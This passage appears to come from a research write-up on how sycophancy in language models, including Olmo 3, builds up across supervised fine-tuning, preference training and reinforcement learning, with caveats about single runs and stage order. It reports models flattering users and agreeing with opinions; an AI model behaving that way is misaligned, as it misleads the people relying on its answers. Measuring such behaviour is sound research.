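In all three families, most of the final sycophancy was already there after SFT. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In Olmo 3, agreement with opinions rose much more, by 11.7 points, in the reinforcement learning stage after DPO.

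These results suggest that repeating only DPO, as Pollanen did, could miss much of the path dependence of sycophancy. If most of the behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT, much of its variation between runs may come from those stages too. Studies should also report different kinds of sycophancy separately, since SFT made Olmo 3 less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to flatter.

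Yang and colleagues cannot tell from these checkpoints whether order matters, because all three families went through SFT before preference training. Preference training might have added little because SFT had already taught the models to flatter, and it could have had a larger effect if it had come first. They also had only one training run per family, so a change of a few points between stages might not recur in another run.
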